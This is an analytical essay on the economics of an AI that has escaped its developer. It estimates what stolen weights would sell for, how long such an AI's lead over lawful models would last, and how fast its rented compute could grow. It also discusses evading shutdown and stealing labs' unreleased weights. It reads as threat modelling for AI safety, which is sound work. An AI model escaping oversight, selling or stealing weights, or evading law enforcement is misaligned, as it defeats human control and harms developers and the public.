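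Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. If the employee's money doubles relative to the fund's every year, catching up takes 13 years. A commenter thought even this was generous. If the fund earns 5% a year and the employee earns 10%, it takes about two centuries. But an employee who knows the fund's trading strategies could sell them to other funds, and Xu and Shulman think such a person may leave with closer to 10% of the fund's wealth than 0.01%. Similarly, Alice could sell its weights to Beta, a company that wants to compete with Alpha.

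To value the weights, they assume that a monopoly on AI of Alice's ability is worth one to three times the training cost, or $1 trillion to $3 trillion. They also assume that competition from Beta halves the available profits and that Beta wins 10–50% of the market. The lowest figures give

$1 trillion × ½ × 10% = $50 billion

which is the bottom of Xu and Shulman's range for what the weights are worth to Beta. The highest figures give $3 trillion × ½ × 50%, or $750 billion. Their own upper figure is $1.5 trillion, which leaves out the halving.

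Ben Pace objected in the comments that going from one seller to two may destroy much more than half of the profit, because the two can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Pace still expected the weights to be worth buying. Xu replied that in theory perfect competition does drive the price down to the cost of one more unit, which is very low for software. Xu was unsure what happens in practice and had looked briefly for data but found none.

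Some evidence now partly supports Xu and Shulman and shows that two sellers can both make money. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, two pricing programs earned most of the extra profit a monopolist would, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still charged well above their compute costs during a price war.

The number of sellers wouldn't stay at two. Once Beta has paid for the weights, Alice can sell the same file to a third company and a fourth. Alice can't credibly promise not to, since nobody can sue it, so Beta would offer less. Each sale also makes the weights less scarce, which lowers their value, and adds a competitor for whatever work Alice sells itself.

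A buyer in 2026 could also download a model like Kimi K3 for free, so it would pay only for the stolen model's lead of a few months, and would risk prosecution for buying it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, not a trillion. The bottom of Xu and Shulman's range is 5% of the training cost, or $25 million for a model that cost $500 million to train. That would rent about 1,000 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each.

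The erosion argument doesn't rule out this kind of income. A sale of weights is a single payment, so it raises the AI's starting capacity without changing *p*/*c*. If the AI then broke even on ordinary work, it could keep those 1,000 GPUs indefinitely.

### A lead of nine years or a few months

The commenter who imagined someone with GPT-3 in 2011 gave that person a nine-year lead. That person could have sold machine-written text for years before anyone else offered it, although the comparison ignores the cost of running GPT-3 on 2011 computers. An AI that escaped today would have a much shorter lead.

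Xu and Shulman estimate Alice's value by assuming that investors see powerful AI coming. They quote Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who argues that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile six months earlier to spend half as much on a slightly weaker one. Their own reasoning also suggests that, in that world, Alice would always have competitors about half a year behind.

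The most visible gap in 2026 between a lab's best model and what the public could use was even shorter. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April because of its hacking ability. In June, the company's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* introduced a model of the same class for general use, although its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. If a copy of Mythos Preview had escaped in April, it would have had about two months before anyone could pay for similar ability in most kinds of work.

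It would have faced a serious rival even sooner. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. GPT-5.5 went on sale that same month.

Open-weight models take longer to catch up, and the lag depends on what is being measured. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to May 2026 with earlier closed models on its index of general ability. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects newer results for particular skills, and *How far behind are open models?* compares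 17 benchmarks, some of which have never been public.

| What was tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 to 6 months |
| General ability of GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | about 6 months |
| Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
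| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The last row probably matters most for paid work. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test but not on a private one, and a client's job is much more like a private test. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because labs don't always release their best models.

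A rogue AI with leading weights might thus have two months before the developer or a rival sold the same ability, and four to ten months before open-weight models matched it. After the commercial release but before open-weight models caught up, it could still earn the markup that a lab charges.

### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Competitors also lower the price of any ability they already have. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

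Some abilities got cheaper much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, cite GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that new models outperform old ones and also do the old ones' work for less. A rogue AI that kept its original weights would fall behind on both performance and price.

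A rogue AI's own costs would fall too, but only a little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study that attributes the falling price of a fixed ability to hardware, by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and to better algorithms, by a factor of about 3, at least for open-weight models. A rogue AI would benefit from cheaper hardware and could copy some tricks for running a model efficiently, but it would gain nothing from new models that need less computation. If prices fall 13-fold in a year and its costs fall by a factor of 1.3, its *p*/*c* falls tenfold, or about 17% a month. In a year like 2026, when GPU rents rose for months, its costs might not fall at all.

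Other researchers find much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that the price per token at a given level of ability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. It didn't fall in the last six months of that period. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap and capable new models went on sale. Zhang and colleagues used data from a marketplace where developers buy access to models, and put the decline at about 70% a year.

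The estimates differ partly because Roodman follows the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu measures the whole range of models on sale. A buyer who only wants the job done will look for the cheapest model that can do it, so Roodman's measure is closer to the competition a rogue AI would face. But it may exaggerate the fall in prices. Epoch AI warns in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Zhu found no clear evidence that the price of a completed task has fallen, though the task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's lowest prices.

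### Five months at three dollars for one

Suppose a rogue AI begins with $3 of income per $1 of cost and reinvests everything once a month. Competition cuts that ratio by a fifth each month, close to Roodman's average rate. If its capacity starts at 1, the growth rule gives

| Month | *p*/*c* | Capacity at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 13.8 |
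| 4 | 1.54 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 26.1 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 25.6 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 20.2 |
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.8 |

Capacity grows 26-fold in five months, and then growth stops. If the AI carries on with the same model, it has less compute after eleven months than it started with. It would do better to switch to a newer open-weight model in the sixth month, which might let it break even and keep most of its gains.

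An AI that starts with the eight B300s that Kimi K3 needs would have about 209 GPUs after five months, which cost $1.65 million a month at November's rates. That spending is on the scale of a substantial criminal enterprise or a respectable small company, but it is only about a two-thousandth of what Anthropic spends. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

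The result depends enormously on how quickly the lead disappears. The next table keeps the starting ratio of 3 and applies the different estimates of falling prices, with the AI's own costs held constant:

| Rate at which *p*/*c* falls | Months of growth | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 31% a month (the GPQA Diamond example) | 3 | 9-fold |
| 20% a month (close to Roodman's average) | 5 | 26-fold |
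| 70% a year (Zhang and colleagues) | 11 | about 710-fold |
| 40% a year (Zhu) | 26 | about 2.5 million-fold |

The last figure leaves out the AI's own effect on prices. But if Zhu's rate applied to finished work, and a rogue AI really did begin by earning $3 for every $1 it spent, competition would be far too slow to contain it.

The starting ratio matters just as much. An agent with Claude Fable 5.2's success rate on the Remote Labor Index would earn about $12 per dollar of compute if clients still paid human prices. If the ratio started at 12 instead of 3, fell by the same fifth each month, and the agent never ran out of customers, it would grow for a year and multiply its capacity by more than three million.

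No agent has come close to either ratio in an open market, where agents have mostly had trouble finding customers. A short lead makes that trouble very costly, as the original case shows when something goes wrong:

| Change to the 26-fold case | Total growth |
|---|---|
| Authorities shut down a tenth of the machines each month before they earn anything | 15-fold |
| The AI sells only 80% of its capacity | 8.7-fold |
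| Customers pay a month late | 7.1-fold |
| The first two months go by without a sale | 3.6-fold |
| The AI sells only half of its capacity | 1.8-fold |

Late payment does so much damage because the AI can reinvest only every second month. It reinvests at the ratios 3, 1.92 and 1.23, and misses 2.40 and 1.54 while it waits to be paid. (The fourth row assumes that it doesn't rent GPUs until it has work for them.) Selling 80% of its capacity has exactly the same effect as starting a month late, because the AI loses its best month either way.

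A lawful startup with a temporary lead could borrow against its future income and expand immediately. A rogue AI has to fund its growth from its earnings, so it would be smallest when its margin was highest.

### Customers who are slow to switch

If companies take a long time to adopt better or cheaper AI, prices for finished work may fall more slowly than prices for tokens, and the lead could last longer.

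Zhang and colleagues have the best data on how quickly buyers switch. They followed every model version sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can change models by editing one line of code. The typical leading model lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and had about 4% of its original share left after a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, and rivals' price cuts accounted for almost none of it. These buyers switched mainly to get better models, so a rogue AI with aging weights couldn't count on low prices to keep them.

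How fast a leading model loses its share of use depends on the kind of work. In programming, its share halves in nine weeks. In role-play, that takes seven months, which would give a rogue AI selling companionship more time to earn. In translation, the share doesn't decline, probably because older models already translate well enough. But that also means many suppliers can do the work, so the stable share would help a rogue AI little.

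OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly, because these companies have built and tested their own systems around a particular model. Even on OpenRouter, some customers evidently keep paying old prices for old models. Developers there rarely changed a version's price after launch, and the market grew so fast that the median leading model still on sale after a year took in only 8% less revenue than at first.

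Anthropic's accounts also suggest that a margin can outlast the lead in ability that created it, at least for a while. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Anthropic still took in far more than it spent on compute and infrastructure in the quarter that ended in September.

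But slow switching protects suppliers that already have customers. A company that is slow to replace its AI provider is unlikely to try an anonymous newcomer. A rogue AI would benefit if it signed up clients in its first weeks and they stayed out of habit, which would make the early months even more important.

A rogue AI would earn more if lawful suppliers were slow to offer the same finished work. Suppose only a tenth of the world's translation buyers have used AI. The rest could still get a low price if a few agencies used AI and competed for their business. Slow adoption by buyers keeps prices up only where suppliers are also slow to adopt AI.

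### Models the labs hold back

A delayed release helps a rogue AI more directly if the AI is a copy of the model that the lab is holding back. In the worked case, each month of delay adds a month at the full ratio of 3, which triples the final result. A one-month delay raises growth from 26-fold to 78-fold, and a two-month delay raises it to about 235-fold.

Labs delayed releases in 2026. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

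These precautions are sensible, but they could reduce the competition a rogue AI faces. A lab is most likely to hold back a model that behaves badly in tests, and such a model is presumably also more likely to go rogue. If it escaped, no company would be selling an identical one.

One company's delay lengthens the lead only until another lab sells something as good, which took weeks in the case of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn. The lead would last long only if all the leading labs held back at the same time, or if the stolen model were well ahead of everything its developer's rivals had.

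A delay in training new models has a weaker effect. It keeps today's best models at the top for longer, but they are already on sale, so an escaped copy would have plenty of competition.

### Keeping pace with the labs

A rogue AI could extend its lead by improving itself, but a commenter in the 2024 discussion of Segerie's post doubted that it could do so fast enough. The commenter argued that, to stay relevant, a rogue AI would have to improve as quickly as the leading labs despite having far less compute, while constantly evading people trying to shut it down. Once it was spending serious money, it would also have to fool ordinary law enforcement.

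The AI in the worked case has far less compute than leading AI labs. If each of its 209 GPUs performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for a B300, together they perform about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took ten times that, so the AI would need ten years to repeat the training run. Repeating the run for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, would take more than ten months. During either run, the GPUs would earn nothing and cost $1.65 million a month. Meanwhile, the compute that labs use to train their leading models has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI.

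A rogue AI could also improve without training a model from scratch. Segerie replied that people working on open-source AI would keep finding better ways to compress and run models, and that a rogue AI could use their discoveries. Another commenter suggested that an AI good at hacking could steal the labs' progress. It could also download each new open-weight model, which would keep it a few months behind the best. But anyone can download the same model, so it would gain no lead, and it would be handing its business to a different AI that might not share its aims. Only stealing unreleased weights would renew its lead, and it would have to do this again every few months.

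Both sides of the 2024 discussion accepted that the labs might slow down. One participant worried mainly that if the labs paused because their models had become dangerous, a rogue AI that kept improving could overtake them. The commenter who had raised the problem of keeping pace answered that a world able to coordinate such a slowdown could also throttle rogue AIs. The other participant thought that cutting rogue AIs off completely might be considerably harder than slowing the labs, because companies have human employees and so are easier to track. In that participant's view, capable AIs at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

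A slowdown would affect the margin less. Existing models would stay on sale, so a rogue AI no better than these models would still roughly break even, but it would stop falling further behind each month. With 209 GPUs it could train a model like Kimi K2.5 within a year. To gain a lead, it would have to train a better model than the labs already sold, which could take many years unless it found a much more efficient way to train.
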